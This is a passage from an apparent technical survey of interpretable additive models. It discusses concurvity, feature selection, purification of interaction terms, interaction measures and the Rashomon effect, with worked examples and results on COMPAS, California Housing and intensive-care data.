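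A test on brain scans compared this method with other ways of removing correlation, but not with the concurvity penalty. The task was to identify heavy drinkers, and the researchers had resampled the training data so that age was a misleading clue. On balanced test data, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.614. Three methods that remove age information from the network's predictions or features reached between 0.614 and 0.642, while giving age its own additive term in the refitted layer reached 0.686. A network trained on balanced data reached 0.702. Someone who wants the effect of one feature with the others held fixed can therefore do better by estimating overlapping terms carefully than by forcing them not to overlap.

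### Selecting features instead

An older response to concurvity is to leave redundant features out. Kovács (2022), in *Feature selection algorithms in generalized additive models under concurvity*, compared ten selection methods for GAMs, one of them new. In the simulated dataset, seven features overlap heavily, but the outcome depends directly on only three of them:

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin X_6 + \text{noise}.$$

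Most methods without a limit on concurvity, including Lasso-type methods, kept four or more features, some of them redundant. Lasso-type methods use an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each term and so shrinks weak terms to exactly zero. If two features overlap but each improves the fit a little, these methods may still keep both.

Two of the methods use HSIC to choose features that depend strongly on the outcome but little on one another. Both left out $X_6$ and chose $X_7$, which has no direct effect. Their models explained 76.9 and 47.9 percent of the outcome's variance, against 85.0 percent for the model with all seven features. Kovács attributes the failure to the methods checking features only in pairs, because several features together can reproduce another. The new method searches for the most accurate set in which no feature has a concurvity index above 0.5 with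 all the others combined. It found the three correct features in 21 of 30 runs and explained 85.3 percent of the variance.

Siems and colleagues repeated this simulation with NAMs and compared their penalty with L1. The feature importances come from the best of 20 runs in each setting.

| Training | Variance explained | Average $R_\perp$ | Importance of $X_1$, $X_5$, $X_6$ | Highest importance of any other feature |
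|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0.129, 0.043, 0.097 | 0.066 |
| Concurvity penalty | 79.3% | 0.03 | 0.132, 0.088, 0.125 | 0.070 |
| L1 penalty | 79.1% | 0.21 | 0.106, 0.037, 0.147 | 0.009 |

They conclude that both penalties identify the right features, because the three direct causes rank highest under both. But the concurvity penalty leaves $X_2$, at 0.070, close behind $X_5$, at 0.088. The L1 penalty separates the direct causes from the rest much more clearly, but hardly reduces the correlation between the curves. On California Housing, L1 raised the error more than the concurvity penalty did and erased the peaks in the latitude curve at San Francisco and Los Angeles.

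The two penalties serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. An L1 penalty can remove a feature that is unrelated to the rest but has a small real effect, which the concurvity penalty would not penalise. *dnamite* (2025), a software package for NAMs, selects features by multiplying each feature's curve by a trainable gate that can close completely. A penalty determines how many gates stay open.

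Feature selection is no less arbitrary than the concurvity penalty when features are interchangeable. In Kovács's simulation, $X_5$ is the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise, so a curve for $X_3$ can replace the one for $X_5$. When Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on both sets of features, the RMSE was 0.528 with $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and 0.539 with $X_3$ instead of $X_5$. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so someone who didn't know the formula would have little reason to prefer the correct set.

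### When an arbitrary choice is good enough

A single stable solution may be enough for automating decisions, as Zhang and colleagues argue. A bank that uses one fixed model can check its curves, remove implausible ones and explain each score by the terms that produced it. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that another training run would have used a different feature, as long as the features remain correlated.

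If they stop doing so, the choice also affects predictions. In the stroke example, any division of the step between the age curve and the blood-pressure curve gives an absolute correlation of 1. The concurvity penalty therefore leaves two solutions, each with the whole step in one curve. For the 65-year-old with low blood pressure, one solution predicts a risk of 11.9 percent and the other 1.8 percent.

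Concentrating an effect in one feature can also make a model fragile. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature and one of them starts to read 10 degrees too high. A model with the curves $x/2$ and $x/2$ is off by 5. A model that relies on one sensor is off by 10 if that sensor fails and unaffected if the other one does. Agarwal and colleagues designed feature dropout to spread effects over correlated features, whereas the concurvity penalty does the opposite. Spreading protects against a faulty input, but it makes each feature look less important than it would alone.

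An arbitrary choice is misleading when the goal is to learn about the data. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos make the same distinction in *Extending Greedy Feature Selection Algorithms to Multiple Solutions*, where they say that one selected set is acceptable for prediction but not sufficient for discovery if several sets would do. Kovács's data on the strength of concrete provide an example. The new method selected cement, slag, water and age, and explained 84.4 percent of the variance in strength. One of the HSIC methods selected superplasticizer, an additive that makes wet concrete flow, instead of water, and explained 81.6 percent. Both sets stay below the concurvity limit. A reader of either model sees no curve for the missing ingredient and might conclude that it is unrelated to strength. But manufacturers choose the amount of superplasticizer according to the ratio of water to cement, so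 the remaining features carry much of the same information.

When features are exactly redundant, their combined contribution does stay fixed. For the identical features, the straight lines, the bent curves and the step with its sawtooth all add up to $x$. A plot of this sum over the feature combinations that occur in the data would therefore look the same in every run. It would show what the group contributes, but not how much of that belongs to each feature.

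## Interactions: what the curves show when features act jointly

Two features can be completely unrelated and still need to be read together, because the effect of one may depend on the value of the other. Such a dependence is an interaction, while a main effect is the part of a prediction that is due to one feature alone. An additive model has no place for interactions, so designers often add terms for pairs of features, each of which they can plot as a heat map:

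$$F(x) = \beta + \sum_k f_k(x_k) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

EBMs with pairwise terms and the pairwise versions of NAMs have this form. The extra terms recover much of the accuracy lost by requiring additivity. But a function of two features can express anything that a function of one of them can, so part of a curve can move into a heat map without changing any prediction. This happens even if the features are independent and the data unlimited.

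### The same predictions with contradictory main effects

Suppose a risk score rises by 1 if a patient takes both of two drugs, and stays at 0 otherwise. The obvious description is a logical AND interaction with no main effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can produce the same outputs with an OR in place of the AND. The table gives four versions of the drug model.

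| Version | Constant | Step in A's curve | Step in B's curve | Pair term for neither, one, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, +1 |
| OR, subtracted | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Falling curves | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0, +1, +3 |
| Purified | 0.25 | +0.5 (from −0.25 to +0.25) | +0.5 (from −0.25 to +0.25) | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 |

Every version gives a score of 0 to patients who take neither drug or only one, and 1 to patients who take both. Yet a doctor who looked only at the curves would think drug A harmless in the AND version, harmful in the OR version and protective in the version with falling curves. In the purified version, the pair term depends only on whether the patient takes exactly one drug, which is the pattern of an exclusive or (XOR). If a model's score is instead the OR of the two drugs, its purified pair term has the same XOR pattern and the same size, but the opposite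 sign.

In general, any function $g$ can change places:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = \big(f_1(x_1) + g(x_1)\big) + \big(f_{12}(x_1, x_2) - g(x_1)\big).$$

Centring removes only constants, so it doesn't stop part of a feature's effect from moving between its own curve and a pair term. In *SCAN*, Park and colleagues warn that the terms of their trained model can't be interpreted directly for this reason. Their example is the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, in which the curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 1. If the pair term is changed to $x_1(x_2 + 2)$, the slope of that curve has to change to $-1$ to keep every prediction the same.

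The same function can also be written as $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, with no main effects. If the features are independent and have mean zero, every term in all of these versions has mean zero, so each version would pass as centred. Yet the curve for $x_1$ rises, falls or is flat depending on the version.

### Purification on a small table

Lengerich and colleagues settle the matter with a definition. A pure interaction is the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can describe. Purification therefore moves everything that a single feature can express into that feature's curve. The exact conditions come from the functional ANOVA, a classical way of splitting a function into a constant, main effects and interactions. For two features, they are

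$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12}(X_1, X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_{12}(X_1, X_2) \mid X_2 = x_2] = 0$$

for all values $x_1$ and $x_2$, together with the usual centring of $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the pair term is a table, every row and every column must average zero, with each cell weighted by its share of the cases. A row with an average of 0.5 would raise the prediction by 0.5 for everyone in that row, on average, and that is an effect of the row's feature alone. Unless the features are so dependent that one can stand in for the other, the conditions leave only one way to split the function.

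The algorithm, which Lengerich and colleagues call mass-moving, enforces the conditions directly:

1. Subtract from each row of the pair term its average, and add that average to the row feature's curve.
2. Do the same for the columns and the column feature's curve.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the curves and add their averages to the constant.

The table shows the AND version of the drug model, with a quarter of the patients in each of the four combinations of drugs A and B. Each pair of numbers gives the values without and with drug A in the column for A's curve, and without and with drug B in the other columns.

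| Stage | Pair term without A | Pair term with A | A's curve | B's curve | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After the rows | 0, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0, +0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After the columns | +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0, +0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0 |
| After centring | +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 |

One pass is enough here because the cells have equal weights. More passes are needed if 40 percent of the patients take neither drug, 40 percent take both, and 10 percent take each drug alone. After the first pass, the rows still have averages of $+0.096$ and $-0.096$, and each further adjustment reduces the imbalance to 60 percent of its previous size. The steps in the curves again end at 0.5, but the pair term ends at $+0.1$ for patients who take neither drug or both, and at $-0.4$ for those who take only one.

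The 60 percent is the correlation between the two drugs, so purification slows under strong dependence, just as backfitting does. According to a theorem in the paper, each step at least halves the imbalance. That is too optimistic, since at a correlation of 0.96 a step removes only 4 percent of the remaining imbalance. In the paper's simulations, which used equal or randomly drawn weights, almost everything moved in the first pass.

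Tree-based models provide the tables directly because their pair terms are constant within rectangular cells. To get a table from a neural pair term, someone would first have to evaluate the network on a grid, or average it over the data as *SCAN* does.

### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to two kinds of model. One was XGBoost limited to trees with two levels of splits, which does not favor main effects over interactions. The other was an EBM with pairwise terms, which fits the main effects before the pair terms, so less of the main effects ends up in the pair terms.

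Using ProPublica's COMPAS data, they trained models to predict both actual reoffending and the COMPAS score. Purification considerably changed the size of the main effects and sometimes reversed their sign. Many of the main effects read directly from the boosted trees had the opposite sign to those of the other additive models, and the models agreed much better after purification. Someone auditing the score for bias could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about the direction of an effect, even if the model's predictions and the plots were correct.

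On California Housing, the unpurified heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. The paper attributes this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The pair term had probably absorbed one price rise at the latitude of Los Angeles and another at the longitude of San Francisco. The two rises add up where those lines cross, off the coast, and the dataset has no districts there that would correct the sum. The expensive patch disappeared from the heat map once purification had moved the general effects of latitude and longitude into their own curves.

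For deaths in intensive care, predicted from the MIMIC-III data, the effect of purification depended on the feature. The EBM's curve for age hardly changed. Its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that takes part in many of the model's interactions, changed a lot, even though the EBM had fitted its main effects before its interactions. Some curves also became more jagged. Purification doesn't change the model's function, so the jaggedness must already have been in the heat maps, where it is harder to notice.

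Unpurified terms can mislead researchers even when they write the formula themselves. Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants, using simulated outcomes with labels such as "interaction only" and "synergistic". Lengerich and colleagues purified these formulas and found that the "interaction only" outcome had main effects of 0.5 for both variants, while the "synergistic" outcome had main effects of 1.5. The interaction was the same size in both. The original study had drawn a pessimistic conclusion about random forests, but its settings differed mostly in their main effects.

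### Why the answer depends on the distribution

Purification averages over a set of cases, so its result depends on which cases are in the set. In the drug example, if patients choose the two drugs independently, the step in A's curve is the average difference that drug A makes, which equals the share of patients who take drug B. The same score therefore produces a step of 0.1 at a hospital where 10 percent of patients take drug B and 0.9 at one where 90 percent do.

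Even the sign of a step in the curve can change with the patient population. If drug A raises the score by 1 for patients who take drug B and lowers it by 1 for those who don't, the step in A's curve is $-0.8$ at the hospital where 10 percent take drug B and $+0.8$ where 90 percent do. With interactions, the population therefore affects the curve's shape, whereas in the earlier example of the age curve at two hospitals it only moved the whole curve up or down.

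Lengerich and colleagues compare weighting every cell equally, weighting each cell by its observed share of cases, and a mixture of both. The choice of weighting visibly altered the main effects on COMPAS and the curve for blood urea nitrogen near a value of 50. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed signs on COMPAS. Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct weighting, but it is hard to estimate from limited data when there are many features.

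A popular compromise is to treat the features as independent and keep only the observed distribution of each one. *SCAN* purifies its terms in this way, and *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also states that the decomposition depends on this choice of weights. The calculation is then simple, since the pure interaction of two features is

$$F(x_1, x_2) - \mathbb{E}[F(x_1, X_2)] - \mathbb{E}[F(X_1, x_2)] + \mathbb{E}[F(X_1, X_2)],$$

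with $X_1$ and $X_2$ drawn separately. But drawing latitude and longitude separately gives weight to places in the ocean, where the model's predictions are arbitrary. Weighting by the observed combinations avoids this, at the price of slower calculations and of main effects that partly reflect how the features are related.

Post-hoc explanations involve the same choice. SHAP needs a rule for the expected prediction when only some features are known. According to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), every way of splitting a function into main effects and interactions corresponds to such a rule, and vice versa. If the pair terms are pure and the features independent, SHAP gives each feature its main effect plus half of every pair term it belongs to. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses this result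 to compute SHAP values quickly. With a quarter of the patients in each cell, SHAP would assign each drug $0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375$ for a patient on both, which does not reveal that either drug alone would be harmless.

### Models with purity built in

A designer can also restrict the terms so that they are always pure, instead of purifying a trained model. Park and colleagues build every curve in their tensor-product networks from S-shaped steps, and set the two levels of each step so that the step averages zero over the feature's distribution. A pair term is a sum of products such as $\phi_1(x_1)\phi_2(x_2)$. Averaging this product over $x_2$ gives $\phi_1(x_1) \cdot 0$, so every row of the pair term averages zero, and so does every column.

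Researchers trained each model on ten random samples of the data and measured how much its terms varied between runs, relative to their size. On California Housing, this relative variation was 0.071 for a NAM with pairwise terms and 0.035 for the researchers' own network, with similar prediction errors. In some of the NAM's runs, a feature's curve was completely flat, probably because the pairwise terms had absorbed its effect.

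Their tests with simulated data are more worrying for anyone who ranks terms by importance. They used the average size of each fitted term to distinguish terms that affected the outcome from those that didn't. On three functions, the pairwise NAM had AUCs of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the network with pure terms had AUCs of 1.00, 0.94 and 0.96. On the first function, the two models predicted almost equally well, with errors of 3.47 and 3.48.

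Purifying the NAM after training didn't make it stable. Its latitude curve still had a variation score of 0.067, against 0.006 for the network with built-in purity, and the scores for longitude were 0.094 and 0.015. Park and colleagues conclude that the networks themselves vary between runs, on top of the variation that comes from the freedom to move effects between terms. Purification removes only the second kind of variation, because it picks a unique description of each trained function.

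Gaussian processes have a counterpart in orthogonal kernels. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how closely the outputs for two inputs should be related. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, adjust the kernel of each feature so that every function drawn from it averages zero, and multiply the adjusted kernels to get interactions. They compared this with an ordinary additive kernel on data from

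$$y = x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2) + \text{noise}.$$

The ordinary version reached three different solutions from nine random starting points. In the plotted solution, the interaction term contained both the parabola in $x_1$ and the straight line in $x_2$. The orthogonal version reached the same solution all nine times and recovered the curves.

The constraint can also make a model much smaller. For a robot-arm dataset with eight features, earlier work with the ordinary kernel seemed to need an interaction of all eight, but Lu and colleagues explained over 99 percent of the model's variance with two curves and one pair term. Orthogonal kernels are still in use, and *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026) describes the adjustment as the step that makes such a model identifiable. As in the tensor-product networks, though, the terms are pure only if the features are independent.

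### What a plain NAM does with an interaction

A NAM without pair terms has no heat map into which a main effect could disappear. If the outcome involves an interaction, the curves have to approximate it as well as they can. With squared error and enough data, training aims for the additive function closest to the true one. If the features are independent, the curve for $x_1$ in this best approximation is

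$$f_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[F(x_1, X_2, \dots, X_K)] - \beta,$$

the average prediction over all values of the other features. This is also the purified main effect. With two dependent features, the best additive approximation still consists of the purified main effects, as long as purification uses the observed combinations.

An average can describe nobody. *Neural Additive Experts* has a simulation in which $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is $-1$ or $+1$ equally often, and

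$$y = x_1 - \tfrac12 + x_2 \sin(4\pi x_1) + \text{noise}.$$

For each value of $x_2$, the outcome swings through two full waves as $x_1$ increases. The sign of the waves depends on $x_2$, so they cancel in the average, and the NAM's curve for $x_1$ is nearly a straight line. The best curve for $x_2$ is flat, which suggests that $x_2$ is irrelevant, even though it determines whether the outcome is at the top or bottom of a wave.

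If $x_2 = 1$ has probability $p$ instead, the best curve for $x_1$ is $x_1 - \frac12 + (2p-1)\sin(4\pi x_1)$. At $p = 0.05$, this curve closely follows the wave of the majority and is badly wrong for the other 5 percent. More data wouldn't fix this, because the curve is already the best an additive model can do, although the paper describes the problem as overfitting the majority.

### An outcome that depends on the smaller feature

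Zhang and colleagues use a different function to argue that uncorrelated curves need not be understandable:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2.$$

The features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. They could represent a factory's stocks of two parts, measured relative to their averages. Each product needs one unit of each part, so the scarcer part limits production, and each stored part costs 0.1. Zhang and colleagues call $-0.1x_1$ and $-0.1x_2$ the individual effects, which slope downward, and treat the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as an increasing interaction effect.

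The fitted curves should nevertheless rise. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - \tfrac12|x_1 - x_2|.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the features are rarely far apart, so the last term varies little. Its variance is 0.018, compared with 0.608 for $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2$. Two straight lines with slope $+0.4$ therefore explain 97 percent of the variance. The best additive curves are almost exactly these lines, because the distance between the features is nearly unrelated to the level of either feature.

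The two lines have a correlation of 0.9, so the concurvity penalty discourages them. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the curves became less correlated but stayed nonlinearly dependent, and they conclude that the unique contribution of each feature remains hard to decipher. A strong penalty can also favour a worse model, as in the earlier example of two correlated features that both matter. Here, a line with a slope of 0.76 for $x_1$ and a flat curve for $x_2$ incur no penalty, but they add 0.03 to the squared error.

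But is a downward slope the effect that the curves ought to have shown? Purifying the function answers this, and the calculation is simplest for independent features. If $x_1$ rises slightly, the minimum rises by the same amount when $x_1$ is the smaller feature, and otherwise stays where it is. For independent standard normal features, $x_1 = x$ is the smaller one with probability $1 - \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The slope of the purified main effect is therefore

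$$1 - \Phi(x) - 0.1.$$

It is 0.88 at $x = -2$, 0.4 at $x = 0$ and $-0.08$ at $x = 2$. The curve rises up to $x = 1.28$, a range that covers 90 percent of the cases, and then falls slightly. At the correlation of 0.9, the purified main effects are the rising lines that the NAM approximates.

So the downward effect belongs to one way of writing the function. Another way is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 - \max(x_1 - x_2, 0),$$

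where $x_1$ seems helpful and $x_2$ harmful. Someone who knows the factory might still prefer the original formula, because 0.1 is a real storage cost. That is knowledge about the mechanism, and no amount of data on the outcome would single out this formula among the others.

Zhang and colleagues' broader complaint still holds, but for a different reason. An extra unit of $x_1$ raises the outcome by 0.9 when $x_1$ is the scarcer part and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise. The slope of 0.4 is the average of these two effects and isn't the effect in any individual case. A manager who ordered more of a part because its curve rises would improve the outcome only about half the time.

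### Measuring interaction by swapping one coordinate

All the versions of this function make the same predictions, so a measure of interaction that uses only predictions can't depend on how someone writes the function. Di Cecco turns the four-point test for additivity into such a measure, the quadrilateral statistic. Take two cases $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and exchange their values of feature $i$, which gives two new points $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$. Then

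$$Q_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x}).$$

If feature $i$ has no interactions, its contributions and those of all the other features cancel. In the factory example, the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have predictions of 0 and 0.8. Swapping their first coordinates gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with a prediction of $-0.1$, so $Q_1 = 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1$. The storage costs cancel, and only the minimum contributes.

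A more familiar measure, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$, fails on this function. The function is linear on either side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the derivative is zero there, and the whole interaction lies in the kink along that line. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, so their mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The quadrilateral statistic can detect such interactions because the points it compares can lie on different sides of a kink.

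Di Cecco averages $Q_i^2$ over random pairs of cases and adds it, with a weight $\lambda$, to the loss of an unrestricted network. On California Housing, $\lambda = 0.1$ removed 91 percent of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Setting $\lambda = 10$ removed over 99 percent but raised the error to 0.423. Much of the interaction in the unrestricted network was thus unnecessary for its accuracy, but removing most of the small remainder raised the error considerably more.

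The experiment also tests a common way of plotting black boxes, which is to vary one feature and hold the others at their averages. For the factory, such a plot for $x_1$ peaks at 0 if $x_2$ is held at 0, and at 2 if $x_2$ is held at 2. On California Housing, the plots for median income and house age looked much the same at every value of $\lambda$, including zero. Those for latitude and longitude kept changing shape until $\lambda$ reached about 10. Below that value, they depended on where the other features were fixed. Above it, they showed proper shape functions, but the network largely no longer modeled location as a combination of latitude and longitude.

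The initial size of a feature's interactions only weakly predicts whether they survive the penalty, so designers cannot rely on it to choose pair terms. Over twenty runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between initial size and survival averaged only 0.25. In one run on California Housing, the interactions of latitude and longitude were the largest at first but shrank more than a thousandfold, while those of average occupancy were the smallest at first, shrank only sixfold and ended up among the largest.

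Like purification under independent features, the statistic can depend on points that resemble no real case. Exchanging the latitudes of a district in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco produces a point in the Pacific, so part of the measured interaction may concern places where nobody lives. Di Cecco writes that the penalty acts only where there are data, since both original cases come from the dataset, but the swapped points need not lie near any data.

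Di Cecco also argues that a nearly additive network with smooth plots can be easier to interpret than an exactly additive one, whose curves may have to be very rough to make up for the missing interactions. He cites Kolmogorov's theorem that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can represent every continuous function of several variables, although those functions are generally far too irregular to read. The theorem shows that being able to plot each building block doesn't guarantee an understandable effect, but it is weaker evidence about additive models, which don't compose functions this way. When features are independent, the best additive curve is an average of the original function, so it can't be steeper than that function at its steepest. For example, the factory's minimum has a sharp kink, but its purified main effects are smooth.

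### Several curves per feature

*Neural Additive Experts* keeps one plot per feature but replaces the single curve with a band. Each feature has several small networks, the experts, which all receive only that feature. A gate looks at all the features and decides how to weight the experts for the case at hand. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$o_i(x) = \sum_{k} r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i),$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the output of expert $k$ and the weights $r_{ik}(x)$ are positive and add up to 1. The prediction is still a constant plus one number per feature. Since the contribution is a weighted average of the experts' outputs, it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, and these two limits form the band. In the simulation with opposite waves, the band for $x_1$ spans both waves, where the NAM had shown a nearly straight line.

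A penalty on the differences between a feature's experts controls the width of the band. As the penalty grows, the experts converge and the model becomes an ordinary NAM. The paper measures additivity as the share of each contribution's variance explained by the feature's own value, averaged over the features. On California Housing, the trade-off was as follows.

| Strength of the penalty | Additivity | RMSE |
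|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

In the same experiments, a NAM had an RMSE of 0.572, an EBM with pairwise terms 0.492, and XGBoost 0.443. The model comes close to an unrestricted one in accuracy, and a reader has eight plots to look at, without the 28 heat maps needed to show every pair of features. In the plot for longitude, a single curve would mislead between $-120$ and $-119$ degrees, where the band is wide and most districts lie near the bottom. A separate map of latitude and longitude shows that the coast raises prices there, while other places at the same longitude can have lower ones.

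The band shows how much a feature's contribution can vary, but not what makes it vary. To find that out, a reader needs either the map or a study of the gate, which depends on all the features. Reproducing a prediction also requires the weights that the gate assigned to that case, whereas a NAM's predictions can be reproduced from its curves alone.

Here too, effects can be moved between terms. The paper proves that its model can approximate any function with pairwise interactions, and the proof assigns each product $u(x_i)v(x_j)$ to the experts of feature $i$, with the gate responding to feature $j$. It could equally assign the product to feature $j$. If the outcome is $x_1 x_2$, one version of the model has a wide band for $x_1$ and a flat line at zero for $x_2$, and another with the same predictions has the reverse.

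## Equally accurate models with different curves

When features have exact concurvity, or when the same effect can be assigned to either a curve or a heat map, the competing models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. More often, their predictions differ, but too little to choose between their curves by comparing accuracy.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film of 1950 in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is close to that of a reference model, which is usually the best one available:

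$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{ref}})] + \epsilon \,\}.$$

The analyst chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$.

Take again two normal features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with variance 1. A linear model whose slopes miss the true values by $d_1$ and $d_2$ has a squared error of $1 + d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 1.98\,d_1 d_2$. If we accept models up to 1 percent worse than the best, the Rashomon set contains all slopes with

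$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 1.98\,d_1 d_2 \le 0.01.$$

This is a long, thin ellipse in which each slope ranges from about 0.3 to 1.7. With uncorrelated features the range would be 0.9 to 1.1. At a correlation of exactly 1 the ellipse becomes an endless strip, which is the nonidentifiable case.

A model with slopes of 1.7 and 0.3 is worse than the true one, but it takes about 1,600 test cases for the gap in squared error to reach twice its standard error. If the noise had four times the variance, it would take about 6,500. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* attributes the Rashomon effect to noise in the world.

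The same 2025 essay argues that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones, which helps anyone who wants a readable model. But having many good models also makes any single readable one less trustworthy as a description of the data.

### Contradictory curves for race and length of stay

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of training an additive model on ten classification datasets of 457 to 284,807 cases each. The methods included smoothing splines, EBMs, XGBoost restricted to trees with a single split, and the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which penalises differences between neighbouring values of a curve and so produces flat stretches with few jumps. The six best methods had average AUCs between 0.862 and 0.866 across the datasets. XGBoost with deeper trees, which can use interactions, also averaged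 0.866.

One of the datasets was COMPAS, with six features for each of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The same six methods had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745 on this dataset. The standard deviation between runs was 0.014 to 0.017, about five times the gap between the best and worst methods.

The models' curves differ on effects that people would want to know about. The splines and FLAM show a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM shows none. As length of stay increases, risk rises steeply in the splines but stays flat in FLAM. Someone who picked the model with the highest AUC would pick the EBM variant and might conclude that the data contain no racial difference. Chang and colleagues think this would probably be a mistake, because an AUC 0.002 higher than that of the splines is no reason to believe one curve over another.

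The disagreement about race is more serious than the one about length of stay. Chang and colleagues note that splines extrapolate too confidently where there are few cases, and cite the length-of-stay curve as an example. Sparse data can't explain the disagreement about race, because the dataset includes 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants.

### Sparse and dense models

The EBM variant that Chang and colleagues call best-first differs from an ordinary EBM only in the order in which it adds trees. An ordinary EBM cycles through the features in turn, while the best-first variant always adds the next tree to the feature that reduces the error most. A weak feature may never get a tree before training stops, especially if stronger, correlated features already account for its effect.

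The result is a sparse model, which relies on few features, while the ordinary EBM is dense. To measure the difference, Chang and colleagues removed all the curves from each trained model, leaving only its constant. They then put the curves back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and recorded how fast the error fell. On their scale, an extremely sparse model scores near 0 and a dense one near 50. The ordinary EBM averaged 20.4 and the best-first version 16.2.

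A sparse model is easier to read, but it may make worse predictions for small groups. The table compares the cross-entropy of the two versions on COMPAS and the Adult census data.

| Group | People | Dense EBM | Sparse EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS, Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% |
| COMPAS, white | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
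| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Adult, white | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Adult, "other" | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can discriminate against rare groups. The COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this. A test set with 15 percent of the defendants contains about five Asian people and one or two Native Americans, and the sparse model did better for the Native Americans. Retraining the dense EBM without race raised the loss for Asian defendants by 6.1 percent, but that result depends on the same 31 people. On Adult, the sparse model was worse for every racial group, so the two versions weren't equally accurate, though the 19 percent increase for 271 people is well above the overall 5 percent.

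The reasoning behind the conclusion is stronger than the numerical evidence for it. Overall loss is an average over all cases, so a change in a small group barely affects it. Even if the increase of 0.03 for Asian defendants is real, it adds only 0.00015 to the average for the whole dataset, too little for an analyst comparing models by overall accuracy to notice.

### Inductive bias

Many models can fit the same data equally well, and the one that training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some functions over others that fit equally well. Splines tend toward smooth curves, FLAM toward flat ones, and trees toward steps.

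Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters using data for which they knew the true curves. They kept the real features of six datasets but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a trained additive model. They used five kinds of model as generators: EBM, XGBoost, splines, FLAM and logistic regression. Then they trained every method on the new outcomes and measured how far its curves were from the true ones.

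Each method tended to do best on data generated by a similar method. On intensive-care data, splines recovered the effect of blood pressure well when splines had generated the outcomes and poorly when FLAM had, and FLAM did the reverse. The tree-based methods learned abrupt changes at pressures of 175 and 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Their curves for the real outcomes change at the same two values, so a jump in a tree-based curve isn't sufficient evidence of a jump in risk.

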